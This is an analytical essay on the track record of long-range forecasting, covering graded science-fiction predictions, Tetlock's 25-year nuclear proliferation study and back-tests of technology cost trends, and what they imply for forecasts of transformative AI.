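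Grading by hand is slow. In *Who's track record of AI predictions would you like to see evaluated?*, Spicer (2025) hoped that language models could make it fast enough to cover many more forecasters. *Automating Arb's Big Three Report* describes a first trial, in which he gave the models a newspaper article by Asimov. OpenAI's GPT-4o found between 6 and 17 predictions in it, depending on the run, even on settings meant to make its answers repeatable. A newer model, o1, was more consistent and found between 12 and 17. In a typical run, ten of the fourteen predictions on Arb's list matched something the model had found, and seven of those ten got the same score.

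This agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because the model's scores were generally harsher than Arb's and Spicer adjusted his instructions a few times to bring them closer. He expected more examples to raise the agreement to about 90%, but that would mostly show that a model can learn to imitate Arb. Today's models are much better than those two and could probably apply any given set of rules more reliably, but somebody would still have to choose between Arb's rules and Luu's.

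The varying number of predictions is a problem for human graders too, because calculating a hit rate requires a list of separate claims, and an essay about the future doesn't include one. Luu counted a group of Kaku's failed predictions about nearly free microchips as one, because they all followed from the same mistake. Counting them separately would have made Kaku's hit rate even lower.

### Forecasts with arguments and probabilities

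Karnofsky thinks today's AI forecasts deserve more trust than those of Asimov and the other two writers. The three gave no probabilities and little reasoning, and he has the impression that they were mostly making casual guesses. Forecasts of transformative AI draw on surveys of hundreds of AI researchers and on reports that took Open Philanthropy's staff thousands of hours. Many of the people involved have also practised putting probabilities on their beliefs.

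Karnofsky has a similar answer to the charge that past forecasters were overconfident. Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, whose 1967 book Albright graded, got about 45% of their forecasts right. Muehlhauser thought they had been claiming 90 to 95% confidence, which would make them grossly overconfident. Karnofsky replies that people can be too sure of themselves and still make interesting predictions that have a reasonable chance of being right. Stating honest probabilities would fix the overconfidence but would not improve the forecasters' resolution, which is their ability to tell which forecasts will come true. A person deciding what to do about AI needs to know whether one particular claim is right.

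Luu doubts that the extra care achieves much. He mainly criticizes the model in one of Open Philanthropy's long reports, which estimates when transformative AI will arrive from the computing power it might need. By his account, the model's probability of transformative AI runs from 34% to 88% depending on how much cheaper computing gets after 2025, and its author, who was not a hardware specialist, had little basis for the figure she chose. Luu would rather hear someone say that 80% feels about right, because that is clearly a guess, whereas a long report can make the same number look well supported.

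This is a serious objection to that model, and it shows that neither length nor probabilities guarantee accuracy. But Luu could make it in 2022, decades before most of the forecast can be tested, because the report set out its assumptions. Nobody could object in this way to Heinlein's prediction that medicine would conquer cancer, the common cold and tooth decay, because he gave no reasoning to check. Forecasts with stated reasoning have the advantage that people can examine and correct them before the date arrives, though this doesn't establish that they have been more accurate.

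One commenter suspected that institutions' forecasts might even be less accurate than Asimov's. He argued that institutions want to look respectable, so their reports open with official definitions and defer to official bodies instead of trying to get the answer right. He suggested judging AI forecasts by the record of consultancies and think tanks. Arb's data collector replied that Open Philanthropy's bias towards respectability seemed fairly small, and that the Big Three had a huge bias towards being entertaining. The study Open Philanthropy commissioned doesn't clearly support either of them, since RAND and NASA are both respectable and had very different scores.

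Karnofsky has a more modest argument that doesn't require AI forecasts to be better than the old ones. Perhaps they are like Asimov's, with about a 50% chance of being right, or like Heinlein's, and nearly worthless. Either way, he says, the possibility is serious enough to deserve attention. If we thought the two cases equally likely and used the hit rates on difficult predictions, the chance would be about 27%. Even Luu's 7% would be a lot for an event on the scale of the industrial revolution.

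Neither the 50% nor the 7% hit rate can serve as a starting estimate of the probability of transformative AI. The share of Asimov's predictions that came true depends on which things he chose to predict, and another commenter noted that AI taking over scientific research would be a far bigger change than anything on these lists. Predictions that something won't happen also count, and the economist Bryan Caplan has won all 23 of his settled bets, largely by betting against people who had made extreme claims.

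The dispute is evidence against the claim that thoughtful people can't foresee anything about technology thirty or more years ahead. Asimov's prediction of a phone screen is hard to dismiss as lucky or vague, and he made other correct predictions like it. We can't learn from the dispute whether long reports and stated probabilities lead to better forecasts than his, because none of the predictions that Arb or Luu graded came with both.

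Kurzweil's failures are more relevant to short AI timelines. He believed that technology speeds up its own development, but many of the changes he expected by 2009 or 2019 did not arrive by then. Karnofsky calls him too aggressive but thinks he will look prescient, though somewhat early, if AI transforms the world this century. Some forecasts of transformative AI within a few years also depend on a feedback loop, in which AI speeds up AI research. Kurzweil applied his version to nearly everything, including human lifespans, where he had little evidence for it. The AI version is narrower and researchers can try to measure it, so his record is a reason to ask for those measurements before trusting the forecasts' dates.

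## Probability forecasts checked after 25 years

Asimov gave no probability that people would one day read books on their phones, so nobody can tell whether he was nearly certain or just having fun. The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided this problem in 1988 and 1997 by asking people who studied world politics for numerical probabilities about the next 5, 10 and 25 years. The last 25-year forecast period ended in 2022, and Tetlock and colleagues scored the forecasts.

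Their results are probably the best evidence so far that some people can forecast some things decades ahead. They don't show that stating probabilities makes a forecaster more accurate, because everyone in the study stated them.

### Two slow-moving subjects

The forecasts were a small part of Expert Political Judgment, Tetlock's long study of political experts, which mostly covered events one to five years away. Few people expected anyone to show skill at forecasting 25 years ahead, so he asked the longer-range questions only occasionally. Thirteen people answered them in 1988 and 34 in 1997.

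Both groups estimated how likely each of about twenty countries was to declare itself a nuclear power and back the claim with at least one test explosion. The 1997 group also estimated the chances of 40 border changes and secessions, such as a part of Sudan breaking away. Tetlock wanted questions that knowledge would help answer, and he considered it hopeless to try to name the American president 25 years ahead. He therefore chose subjects where change is slow and fairly rare, and left out countries like Iceland, which nobody expected to build a bomb.

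Participants chose probabilities from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points. In 1988, four people counted as proliferation experts because they had spent a good part of their careers on nuclear weapons. In 1997, people counted as experts if they had written about the subject, which eleven had done for proliferation and nine for borders. The non-experts were highly educated generalists rather than random members of the public.

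Tetlock and colleagues compared both groups with two baselines, no change and the true base rate for each period. Nobody could have known the true base rate in advance. It was 12% for proliferation over 25 years.

### Experts and non-experts

| Subject and forecast horizon | Experts | Non-experts | True base rate | No change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proliferation, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
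| Proliferation, 10 years | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Proliferation, 25 years | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| **Proliferation, all** | **0.034** | **0.057** | **0.07** | **0.08** |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| **Borders, all** | **0.097** | **0.092** | **0.13** | **0.15** |

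These are Brier scores, so lower is better. On proliferation, the experts easily beat the non-experts and, at 10 and 25 years, both baselines. Both groups were well calibrated. The experts' advantage came almost entirely from resolution (0.046, against 0.023 for the non-experts), meaning they were much better at telling which countries would acquire nuclear weapons.

Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues list the average 25-year forecasts of whether each country would go nuclear in *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2024), a reply to commentators. For Pakistan, North Korea and India, the three that did, experts gave probabilities between 71% and 75%, while non-experts gave between 51% and 54%. Experts also gave lower probabilities than non-experts for Saudi Arabia, Japan and Taiwan. Their highest forecast for a country that did not go nuclear was 52%, for Iran. One forecaster said in 1997 that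 India and Pakistan were on the edge of declaring themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was five to ten years away. India and Pakistan tested bombs the next year, and North Korea did so in 2006.

Experts did slightly worse than non-experts at forecasting border changes, though the difference could easily be chance. Both groups still beat the base rate, so border changes were predictable to some extent.

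Error also grew 2.5 times faster with the forecast horizon on borders than on proliferation. Some growth is unavoidable because more things change in 25 years than in five, and the error from predicting the true base rate rose by about 0.08 in both subjects. The proliferation experts' error rose by only 0.03, while the border forecasters' error rose by 0.09, which reduced their lead over the base rate from 0.03 to 0.02.

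Another measure, the area under the curve (AUC), shows the same pattern. AUC is the chance that forecasters gave a higher probability to an event that happened than to one that didn't, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1. Between 5 and 25 years, it fell from 0.98 to 0.97 for the proliferation experts and from 0.93 to 0.89 for the non-experts. On borders, it fell from 0.86 to 0.75.

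The proliferation experts faced easier questions than science-fiction writers such as Asimov, so their scores aren't directly comparable. The experts were on the right side of 50% in 96% of their forecasts, and Asimov's hit rate was 44%. But someone who answered "no" to every proliferation question would have been right about 92% of the time. Asimov mostly predicted that new things would happen, which is much harder than predicting that Sweden won't build a bomb.

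### Three countries

The sample includes few people, but the small number of events is a bigger problem. The 25-year proliferation scores depend on five events from only three countries, because Pakistan and North Korea count once for each year in which Tetlock asked about them. India had already exploded a nuclear device in 1974, so the question there was whether it would change its policy and openly become a nuclear power.

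The only proliferation event within five years was Pakistan's tests, for which eleven experts had given forecasts. Tetlock and colleagues calculate that a government acting whenever an expert's five-year forecast reached 30% would have caught 82% of proliferation events, with false alarms in 4% of the other cases. The 82% therefore means that nine of the eleven gave Pakistan at least 30%. The significance tests have a similar weakness, because they treat 126 scores as separate although most countries supply six of them.

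Tetlock and colleagues admit to several other faults. Participants spent roughly a minute on each country. They also could not give a probability between zero and 10%, and Tetlock told them to round down if they were closer to zero. As a result, 65% of answers were zero, and someone who thought a country had a 4% chance of going nuclear gave the same answer as someone who thought it was practically impossible.

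The hurry and the crude scale probably made the forecasts worse, so they can't easily explain why the experts did well. Luck could explain it, since nobody knows, for example, how close Iran came to building a bomb. To test this, Tetlock and colleagues rescored the forecasts as if Iran had succeeded, and the experts' lead grew slightly. When they rescored them as if Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Libya had also acquired bombs, the lead shrank but didn't disappear.

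### Radical Skeptics and Moderate Meliorists

Tetlock and colleagues describe two sides in the dispute over long-range forecasting. Radical Skeptics think that tiny, unforeseeable events can change the course of history, so forecasting politics decades ahead is futile and any apparent skill is luck. Moderate Meliorists agree that accuracy tends to fall with time, but they expect it to fall more slowly in some subjects than in others. They think some subjects stay fairly predictable for decades, especially for people who understand them.

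A skeptic can object that the study favored the forecasters by asking easy questions about a calm period. Tetlock and colleagues concede that they chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a chance, and anyone who read a good newspaper could have ruled out Brazil and Sweden as future nuclear powers. Tetlock and colleagues reply that the experts keep their lead when only the hard cases count. The narrowest version of this test includes only the three countries that acquired nuclear weapons, and it isn't very convincing because it rewards anyone who gives high probabilities. The experts also stayed ahead when the test included Iran, and again when it included Iraq, Syria and Libya, which is better evidence.

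Both schools can explain away almost any result, so Tetlock and colleagues want them to place bets before the next study. They imagine a Skeptic who expects expertise to make no difference beyond five years, give or take 0.1 standard deviations, and a Meliorist who expects a difference of 0.2, give or take 0.15. The actual difference was 0.4 on proliferation and about zero on borders. Those results would count against the Skeptic, but nobody had placed such a bet, and Tetlock and colleagues wrote down the two imagined forecasts after the results were in.

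The Skeptics' strongest claim, that nobody can forecast anything in politics decades ahead, now looks hard to defend. But expertise has succeeded in one case and failed in another, so people still can't be sure beforehand which subjects it will help them forecast.

### How risk adds up over time

Any forecast that an event will happen "within 25 years" combines the risks of many separate years. If the chance is *f* in each year, and the years are independent, the chance that the event happens at least once in *T* years is

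*P* = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*T*

Tetlock and colleagues use the example of a 1% yearly chance of nuclear war. The chance of avoiding war is 99% in one year and 0.99 to the power of 100, or 36.6%, over a hundred years. The chance of at least one war in that time is therefore 63.4%. Adding the yearly risks would give 100%, which is too high, and averaging them would give 1%, which is far too low.

Most people in the study raised their forecasts too little for longer periods. By the formula, a 20% chance over five years becomes 36% over ten and 67% over 25. The proliferation experts came closest to this pattern. In 1997 Tetlock also asked about the use of a nuclear weapon in combat, and the proliferation experts gave an average of 5% for the next ten years and 40% for the next hundred, which matches compounding. The other participants gave 13% for ten years and 42% for a hundred, but 13% over ten years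 compounds to 75% over a hundred.

Tetlock and colleagues suspect that people stick too closely to their first number. They may be right, but people can also have a good reason to give a lower number than the formula does. Suppose someone thinks the yearly risk of nuclear war is equally likely to be 2% or zero. The average is 1%, but the risk over a century is only 43%, because in half the cases there is no risk at all. The formula is correct only for someone who knows the yearly chance and expects it to stay the same.

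Neither condition holds for AI. If the yearly chance were constant, Karnofsky's 10% chance of transformative AI within twenty years would mean about 0.5% a year, and only 19% after forty years. But hardly anyone thinks it is constant, since companies keep spending more and building better systems. People who disagree about AI timelines mostly disagree about how quickly the yearly chance is rising, which the formula can't determine.

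### How fast accuracy falls

Tetlock used to be more pessimistic about long-range forecasts. In a 2015 book he wrote that the accuracy of the experts in Expert Political Judgment had "declined toward chance five years out". Muehlhauser, working for Open Philanthropy, checked the figures and found a smaller decline than he had assumed. The experts' forecasts captured only about 16% of the variation in outcomes one or two years ahead, and about 13% over longer periods, mostly three to five years. Many of the questions were about elections and economic growth, where experts had trouble beating base rates even over short periods.

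Tetlock's later Good Judgment Project, a series of forecasting tournaments, produced the superforecasters. They were roughly as accurate 375 days before a question closed as 125 days before, while ordinary forecasters did about as well as chance at 375 days. Muehlhauser thinks this is compatible with a fairly slow decline in accuracy over longer periods. It is also compatible with a quick fall after the first year, since 375 days is only about 4% of 25 years and most of the project's forecasts looked one to six months ahead.

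Forecasting websites have data on slightly longer periods, and the results are encouraging at first sight. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, analysed about 47,500 forecasts from PredictionBook, a site where hobbyists record their predictions. Forecasts more than five years ahead had a lower, and therefore better, average Brier score (0.140) than those less than a year ahead (0.162).

In *Range and Forecasting Accuracy*, the pseudonymous niplav found that forecasts on the same question generally got more accurate as the date approached. Across different questions, the time span made hardly any difference, probably because people ask easier questions about the distant future. niplav also tried to estimate how far ahead forecasts become no better than guessing. The estimates ranged from less than a day to about 10²¹ years depending on the method, so we can't tell from this data how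 far ahead people can forecast.

On both PredictionBook and Metaculus, events happened less often than people predicted, and the gap was larger for forecasts that looked further ahead. Rethink Priorities fitted a correction to the PredictionBook forecasts that looked more than five years ahead, which would lower a 60% forecast to about 41%. The fit was rough, and Rethink Priorities doesn't recommend applying it to other forecasts. Still, the bias is some reason to slightly lower a forecast probability that transformative AI will arrive by a given year. The AI forecasts that Todd checked underestimated progress, but they covered only 18 months.

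### A question with no stable base rate

Tetlock could not have included transformative AI on his list because he needed events that happen often enough to have a base rate. By Karnofsky's definition, only two past transitions were large enough, and AI caused neither, so a forecaster can't start from a base rate and adjust it, as someone could for Pakistan.

The reasons expertise helped with proliferation don't carry over well either. Daniel Treisman, a commentator on the study, argues that expertise helps most when a subject follows regular causes that aren't obvious to outsiders. Poast, in *Prediction in international relations is hard, sometimes*, adds that proliferation is so technical that a well-informed newspaper reader will miss important details and overestimate how easy it is to build a bomb. Borders change for too many reasons, and outsiders can follow border disputes about as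 well as specialists.

Forecasting transformative AI differs from forecasting nuclear proliferation, though AI is at least as technical as nuclear weapons. By 1988 several countries had built a bomb, and experts knew what building one required. Nobody has built transformative AI, and experts disagree about whether current methods can produce it. Forecasting it is more like asking physicists in 1930, before anyone had discovered nuclear fission, when the first bomb would explode.

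Some questions about AI are more like questions about proliferation. Once one company has built a powerful system, others can see roughly how much computing power, money and talent they need to match it. Experts may be able to forecast the spread of such a system years ahead even if they could not have forecast its arrival.

Short-range forecasts may also show sooner how much AI experts know. In Tetlock's study, accuracy fell most slowly for the forecasters who were ahead at short range. Two subjects are not enough to establish a rule, but if the pattern holds, experts who can't beat generalists on AI questions over two or three years are unlikely to beat them over twenty. Tournaments on AI progress have begun to provide this kind of evidence.

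Poast raises a different problem, which is that many good forecasts are conditional. In 1990 the political scientist John Mearsheimer predicted that Europe would return to large-scale war. Many people consider him wrong, but his argument assumed that NATO would dissolve, and NATO grew instead. Many AI timelines likewise assume that nobody deliberately slows development. If governments or companies do slow it, the late arrival of transformative AI won't show that those forecasts were wrong.

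The study is least helpful on how dangerous AI will be. The proliferation experts scored better than the others on nuclear war because they thought it less likely and it didn't happen. If it had happened before 2007, they would have scored worse, whatever they knew about nuclear weapons. Tetlock and colleagues recommend the logarithmic score for such questions. *The Probability Conflation*, a reply to another article by Tetlock, goes further, arguing that forecasting tournaments are incompatible with the methods used to assess rare, extreme events. A better scoring rule doesn't help much before a catastrophe happens, because until then someone who puts the yearly chance of an AI disaster at 0.1% will keep outscoring someone who puts it at 2%, even if 2% is right.

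## Extrapolating technology trends: what back-tests show

Tetlock waited 25 years for his results because people can't honestly forecast events they already know about. But researchers can test a formula straight away by giving it only the earlier data and comparing its forecasts with the later data, as Lunsford and West did for the economy. Back-testing, or hindcasting, avoids the vague wording and missing outcomes that hampered Muehlhauser's search.

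Other researchers have back-tested forecasts of what technologies will cost, and their results are the strongest evidence that some long-range methods work.

### Two rules for falling costs

Gordon Moore, who later ran the chipmaker Intel, predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would keep doubling, about every two years in the best-known version. Researchers now use "Moore's law" for a more general rule, which is that the cost of a technology falls by a constant percentage each year:

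*y* = *B*e^(−*μt*)

Here *y* is the inflation-adjusted cost of one unit, *t* is the time in years, *B* is the initial cost and *μ* is the rate of improvement.

Wright's law comes from Theodore Wright's 1936 study of aeroplane manufacturing. It links cost to cumulative production, the number of units that manufacturers have ever made:

*y* = *Bx*^(−*w*)

Each time cumulative production doubles, the cost falls by the same share, 1 − 2^(−*w*). *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) estimates that *w* is 0.38 for solar panels, so their cost falls by 23% with each doubling.

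The rules seem to disagree about why costs fall. Under Moore's law, they fall over time whatever anyone does. People usually explain Wright's law as learning by doing. If that is right, a government could make a technology cheaper by buying a lot of it.

But if cumulative production also grows exponentially, at a rate *g*, the two rules give the same forecasts, with *w* = *μ*/*g*. Cumulative production of solar panels doubled about every 2.2 years, and the price fell by about 11% a year, which compounds to the same 23% per doubling.

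### Which rule forecasts better

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, compared these two rules and four others on 62 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware, energy and beer. Each technology had 10 to 39 years of data. For each past year, they fitted every rule only to the earlier data, then forecast the cost in later years.

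One rule, which combined Moore's and Wright's, fitted past data well, but its forecast errors were so large and erratic that it was excluded. The other five rules produced 37,745 forecast errors.

Wright's law did best, with Moore's law close behind. The errors grew at a similar pace for all five rules. The fitted figures imply that a typical forecast was off by a factor of about 1.5 after ten years and nearly 3 after twenty. Moore's law fell further behind over longer periods, but the difference was only of borderline statistical significance. The choice of technology affected the error about ten times as much as the choice of rule.

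Forecasts from Wright's law depend on how much manufacturers will produce. When Lafond and colleagues tested the law on 51 technologies, they used the true future production figures, which a real forecaster would not have. Even with this advantage, it did only slightly better than Moore's law. They explain that cumulative production usually grows so smoothly that knowing it adds little to knowing the date.

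These tests mostly concern costs. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of trend extrapolation, describes a similar test of performance. Zhang and colleagues fitted Moore's law to processor transistor counts from 1970 to 2014, and the actual counts for 2014 to 2018 all fell within the forecast ranges, though four years is a short test.

### How quickly the error grows

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, calculated how large an error to expect in forecasts based on Moore's law. They assumed that the logarithm of a technology's cost changes each year by a constant amount plus a random shock, whose effect is permanent. If a shortage raises the cost this year, forecasts for all later years start from that higher cost.

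Suppose someone forecasts *τ* years ahead. The error has two sources.

- Future shocks push the cost off course. If each has a variance of *K*² and they are independent, their variances add up to *K*²*τ*.
- The forecaster doesn't know the true rate of improvement and has to estimate it by averaging *m* past yearly changes. The variance of that average is *K*²/*m*. The forecast applies the same mistaken rate for *τ* years, which multiplies the mistake by *τ* and its variance by *τ*², giving *K*²*τ*²/*m*.

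Adding the two gives

variance of the log error = *K*²(*τ* + *τ*²/*m*)

The table shows the part in brackets for a short and a long series of data.

| Years ahead | 7 yearly changes | 40 yearly changes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8.6 | 5.6 |
| 10 | 24.3 | 12.5 |
| 20 | 77.1 | 30.0 |
| 30 | 158.6 | 52.5 |

For a forecast ten years ahead, the sum is 10 + 100/7, or about 24, for the short series and 10 + 100/40, or 12.5, for the long one. The typical error grows with the square root of the sum, so it is about 40% larger with the short series. The sum can't fall below 10, however long the series is, because past data can't predict future shocks. Error in the estimated rate accounts for more than half of the variance once the forecast horizon is longer than the period the data cover.

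The forecaster also has to estimate *K*. Measuring errors against that estimate raises the expected squared error by a factor of (*m* − 1)/(*m* − 3), where *m* is the number of yearly changes. The factor is 1.5 for seven changes and about 1.05 for forty.

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on 53 technologies. They made 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead, using only six years of prices for each so that many later years were left to check it against. The errors grew with the forecast horizon as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted.

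The likely reason is that the shocks aren't independent, since a year of unusually fast progress tends to precede another. Farmer and Lafond added a correlation between neighbouring years, and the formula then matched the errors well. However, they chose its strength, 0.63 on their scale, to produce this match, and the average they measured in the individual series was only about 0.25. The match is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, but it is still some evidence, because they used the same value for every technology and it worked for forecasts of one year and of twenty.

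By their figures, the price of transistors fell by about 39% a year over 38 years. If that trend continued for another ten years, transistors would become about 150 times cheaper. With the correction for correlated shocks, there is roughly a two-in-three chance that the true figure is between 47 and 470.

This wide range is still useful because the price falls so fast that an error of this size equals only a little over two years of progress. For solar panels, the same calculation gives an error equal to about seven years of progress, because solar prices fall much more slowly and fluctuate widely relative to that decline.

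### Formulas against experts

In the study Open Philanthropy commissioned, trend analysis had a much higher hit rate than expert opinion, but nearly all the expert forecasts came from one report. Later tests are fairer because the experts and the formulas forecast the same quantity.

In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Meng and colleagues (2021) used versions of Moore's and Wright's laws to forecast the 2019 costs of six energy technologies, starting from several past years, and compared the results with experts' survey forecasts. The formulas' ranges contained the true cost much more often, and their median forecasts were closer to it. CORDIS, the European Commission's service for research results, reports in *How reliable are forecasts of future energy technology costs* that the formulas did better for five of the six technologies,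 and notes that the test covers at most ten years.

The experts were also too sure of themselves. Savage, Davis and colleagues (2021) write in *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* that studies that check old forecasts often find this, with too many outcomes falling outside the experts' ranges. Meng and colleagues also found that experts' forecasts for 2030 generally had narrower ranges than those from the formulas.

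Both the experts and the formulas underestimated progress on nearly all six technologies, probably because government policies and market changes had transformed the whole energy sector. Because the six technologies were all in one sector during the same boom, they aren't six independent tests, and any method that predicted rapidly falling costs would have done well.

*Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs* reports that onshore wind power became cheaper far faster than experts had predicted in a 2015 survey. By 2020, experts expected future costs to be half what the earlier survey had predicted. Extending the long-term trend would also have underestimated the fall in costs. Berkeley Lab, a US government laboratory, estimates that each doubling of wind power cut costs by 35–46% over those five years, two to four times the long-term rate.

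Models also don't always beat experts, because an elaborate model can contain as much guesswork as an expert's opinion. Way, Ives and colleagues (2022) point out in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* that most large energy-economy models have overestimated the cost of renewables and underestimated how fast they would spread. The methods with a good record are simple rules that researchers fit to measured costs.

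Experts may do better when they are asked about a technology's design instead of its future cost. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method that Sievert and colleagues published in 2024. They ask experts how complex a technology's design is and how much each unit needs customising, then use the past record of similar technologies to estimate how fast its cost will fall. When they tried this on solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, 83–100% of the projected ranges overlapped with actual costs. The method could be useful for a new technology with too little data to extrapolate.

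### Missing technologies and broken trends

The most serious objection to the back-tests is that they leave out failed technologies. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen. One was nuclear power, which in the United States became two or three times as expensive over the period they show.

They decided what to drop by looking at each full series, including the years that the forecasts were meant to predict. A forecaster in the early days of nuclear power could not have known to leave nuclear power out.

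Farmer and Lafond repeated the test many times, each time with a random half of the technologies, and got much the same results. This shows that the findings don't depend on a few unusual cases, but it doesn't correct for the bias in the full sample, because every half was drawn from it.

A better reply comes from the study by Nagy and colleagues, who didn't require costs to have fallen. Their data include refined cane sugar, one of the 13 technologies that Farmer and Lafond dropped, and it was among the easiest to forecast. So a technology that hardly improves isn't necessarily a problem for the method, but one whose cost reverses direction is. Neither study includes technologies that nobody manufactured for ten years. Lafond and colleagues took most of their similar data from published studies of falling costs and warn that the data probably have a "strong sample bias".

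There is also less evidence about long-range forecasts than the thousands of forecasts suggest. Judging by the lengths of their data series, only 26 of Farmer and Lafond's 53 technologies had enough data to test a single forecast ten years ahead, and only nine had enough for twenty years. Those nine include milk, aluminium and magnesium.

A second objection is that trends break. Farmer and Lafond, citing *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010), note that the cost of building coal power plants fell for decades and then started rising around 1980. Gambhir (2021) warns that shortages of materials or physical limits on performance could stop costs from falling as they have in the past. Progress can also speed up, as it did with wind. Over very long periods, computing has improved faster than a constant exponential rate, so Nagy and colleagues suspect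 that Moore's law is a good approximation only over shorter periods.

Farmer and Lafond reply that they left the breaks in, so their error estimates already include the effect of breaks about as common and severe as those in their data. They also found that forecasts improved as they used more past data, up to 16 yearly changes, beyond which few series were long enough to test. If rates of progress changed often, old data would have made the forecasts worse.

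This is a good answer for ordinary breaks in a trend, but it doesn't cover a kind of break that none of the 53 technologies has undergone, such as a technology taking over the research that improves it.

Farmer and Lafond's longest forecasts were slightly too optimistic about progress, while those of Meng and colleagues were too pessimistic, so the tests give forecasters no consistent bias to correct for.

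### From a cost to its consequences

People can forecast a quantity well and still be badly wrong about its effects. Kurzweil was roughly right about how many calculations a $1,000 computer would perform in 2009, but such computers did not yet do most of what he had expected.

Solar power is a similar case. The cost of solar electricity depends not only on the price of panels but also on installation, interest rates and, increasingly, storage, and how much of it people use depends on other factors as well. Farmer and Lafond extended the growth trend and found that solar could supply 20% of the world's energy by 2027. In 2026, its share is still far below that. They warned that production was more likely than cost to depart from an exponential trend, but they gave no error range for this forecast. It was an aside in a careful study of prices, and the back-tests provided no support for it.

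The unit of cost can hide important changes. A television counts as one television in the data, however much the picture has improved, and a transistor in a modern chip is very different from one sold separately in the 1960s. This probably makes costs harder to forecast, so better measurements might improve the results. For the same reason, someone in 1970 could have learned very little about how people would use computers from a correct forecast of the price per transistor.

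### What carries over to AI

The record supports forecasting the cost of computing, one of the main inputs to AI. People have measured it for decades, and it has fallen roughly exponentially for most of that time. A forecaster can extend the trend and use the error formula to set a range that widens with each year ahead. Experts who forecast a cost outside that range should explain why.

This support is weaker for measures of what AI systems can do. For example, the trend in the length of tasks that AI can complete has only a few years of data, and it doesn't track a cost. The formula is still a useful warning about how uncertain forecasts from a short series are, but nobody has shown that it gives the right range for such measures.

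The choice between Moore's and Wright's laws could also matter more for AI than it did in the back-tests. If companies suddenly bought far fewer AI chips, costs would fall more slowly under Wright's law but keep falling at the same rate under Moore's law. Nagy and colleagues had too few examples of production departing from exponential growth to settle which law is right.

Lafond and colleagues cite a study by Magee and others in which costs kept falling exponentially even where experience, measured by patents, did not grow exponentially, which favours Moore's law. But they stress that nobody has established whether production causes costs to fall. Cheaper products sell more, so falling costs could instead cause production to grow. Anyone forecasting the effect of a slowdown in AI spending needs to know whether production lowers costs, and the back-tests don't settle that.

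These back-tests don't give a date for transformative AI. A back-test withholds some past data and checks how well a method predicts it, and there is no past data on transformative AI. Forecasters who derive a date from the falling price of computing also have to estimate how much computing transformative AI would take, which can't be estimated from past prices.

This second estimate can easily matter more than the first. Suppose someone thinks that transformative AI will become affordable when computing is somewhere between 10 and 10,000 times cheaper than today. If the price of computing fell as fast as the price of transistors did, it would take about 14 years to cross that range. The error in a ten-year price forecast equaled only about two years of progress, so even a perfect price forecast would leave most of the uncertainty about the date.

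## Is AI more like computing or more like physical technology?

In the back-tests, the choice of technology mattered far more than the choice of formula. Forecasters in the 1960s were also far better at predicting some technologies than others. Anyone who wants to apply the record to AI therefore has to decide which past technologies AI resembles.

### One list, nine fields

Kahn and Wiener's 1967 book listed a hundred technical innovations that they thought very likely by 2000. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had eight experts independently score each forecast from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What were they thinking?"), where 2 meant a good prediction that had come true and 3 meant "not yet". Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average score was 2 or lower.

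By this rule, about 45% of the forecasts passed overall. About 80% of those on computers and communication passed, but no more than 50% did in any of Albright's other eight fields. The four best-rated forecasts were about cheap high-capacity communication, business use of computers, satellite broadcasts to homes, and lasers. The four worst-rated included two about human hibernation and one about mining and digging with nuclear explosives.

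Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, thought this method reasonable enough that he didn't regrade the list himself, but he noted that the five grades are only a ranking, so averaging them isn't strictly valid. If four judges called a forecast a remarkable success and four said it hadn't happened yet, it would average 2 and count as accurate. Muehlhauser guesses that this makes little difference to the overall result. The judges also differed greatly over how many forecasts had come true, and disagreed most about vague ones, such as "new techniques for keeping physically fit".

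Computing may lead partly because its forecasts were easier. "Pervasive business use of computers" is a broad claim about something already under way in 1967, while hibernation for months would have needed a breakthrough. Luck may also have helped, since the hundred forecasts are split among nine fields, an average of about eleven each.

Kahn and Wiener also look much less overconfident in computing than in other fields. They gave odds of up to five to one in favour of the innovations on a second list of 25 "less likely" ones, so Muehlhauser infers that they must have given everything on the main list more than an 83% chance. That confidence was nearly right for computing, where about 80% of the forecasts came true, but far too high for the other fields.

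### Why some technologies improve faster

Albright credits sustained trends in the underlying technology. As computers got better and cheaper, they made more complex applications possible. They also made innovation cheaper, so more people could contribute. But this doesn't explain why chips improved so much faster than engines.

McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009), in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, offer an explanation based on how the parts of a design depend on each other. In their model, an engineer picks a component at random and redesigns it, which also changes the cost of every component that depends on it. The engineer keeps the new version only if the whole group now costs less. If each change affects *d* components, including the one the engineer picked, then after many attempts *t* the cost falls roughly as

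*c* ∝ *t*^(−1/(*γd*))

where *γ* measures how hard it is to improve a single component. Suppose *γ* is 1. If the components are independent (*d* = 1), halving the cost takes twice as many attempts as engineers have already made. If each change affects three components, it takes eight times as many, and if each affects ten, about a thousand times as many. A redesign that helps one part usually makes another worse, so engineers have to throw most of their ideas away.

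In real designs, components differ in how much they depend on one another, so the slowest-improving component comes to account for most of the cost and determines how fast the whole technology improves. If there is only one such component, progress comes in jumps separated by long gaps.

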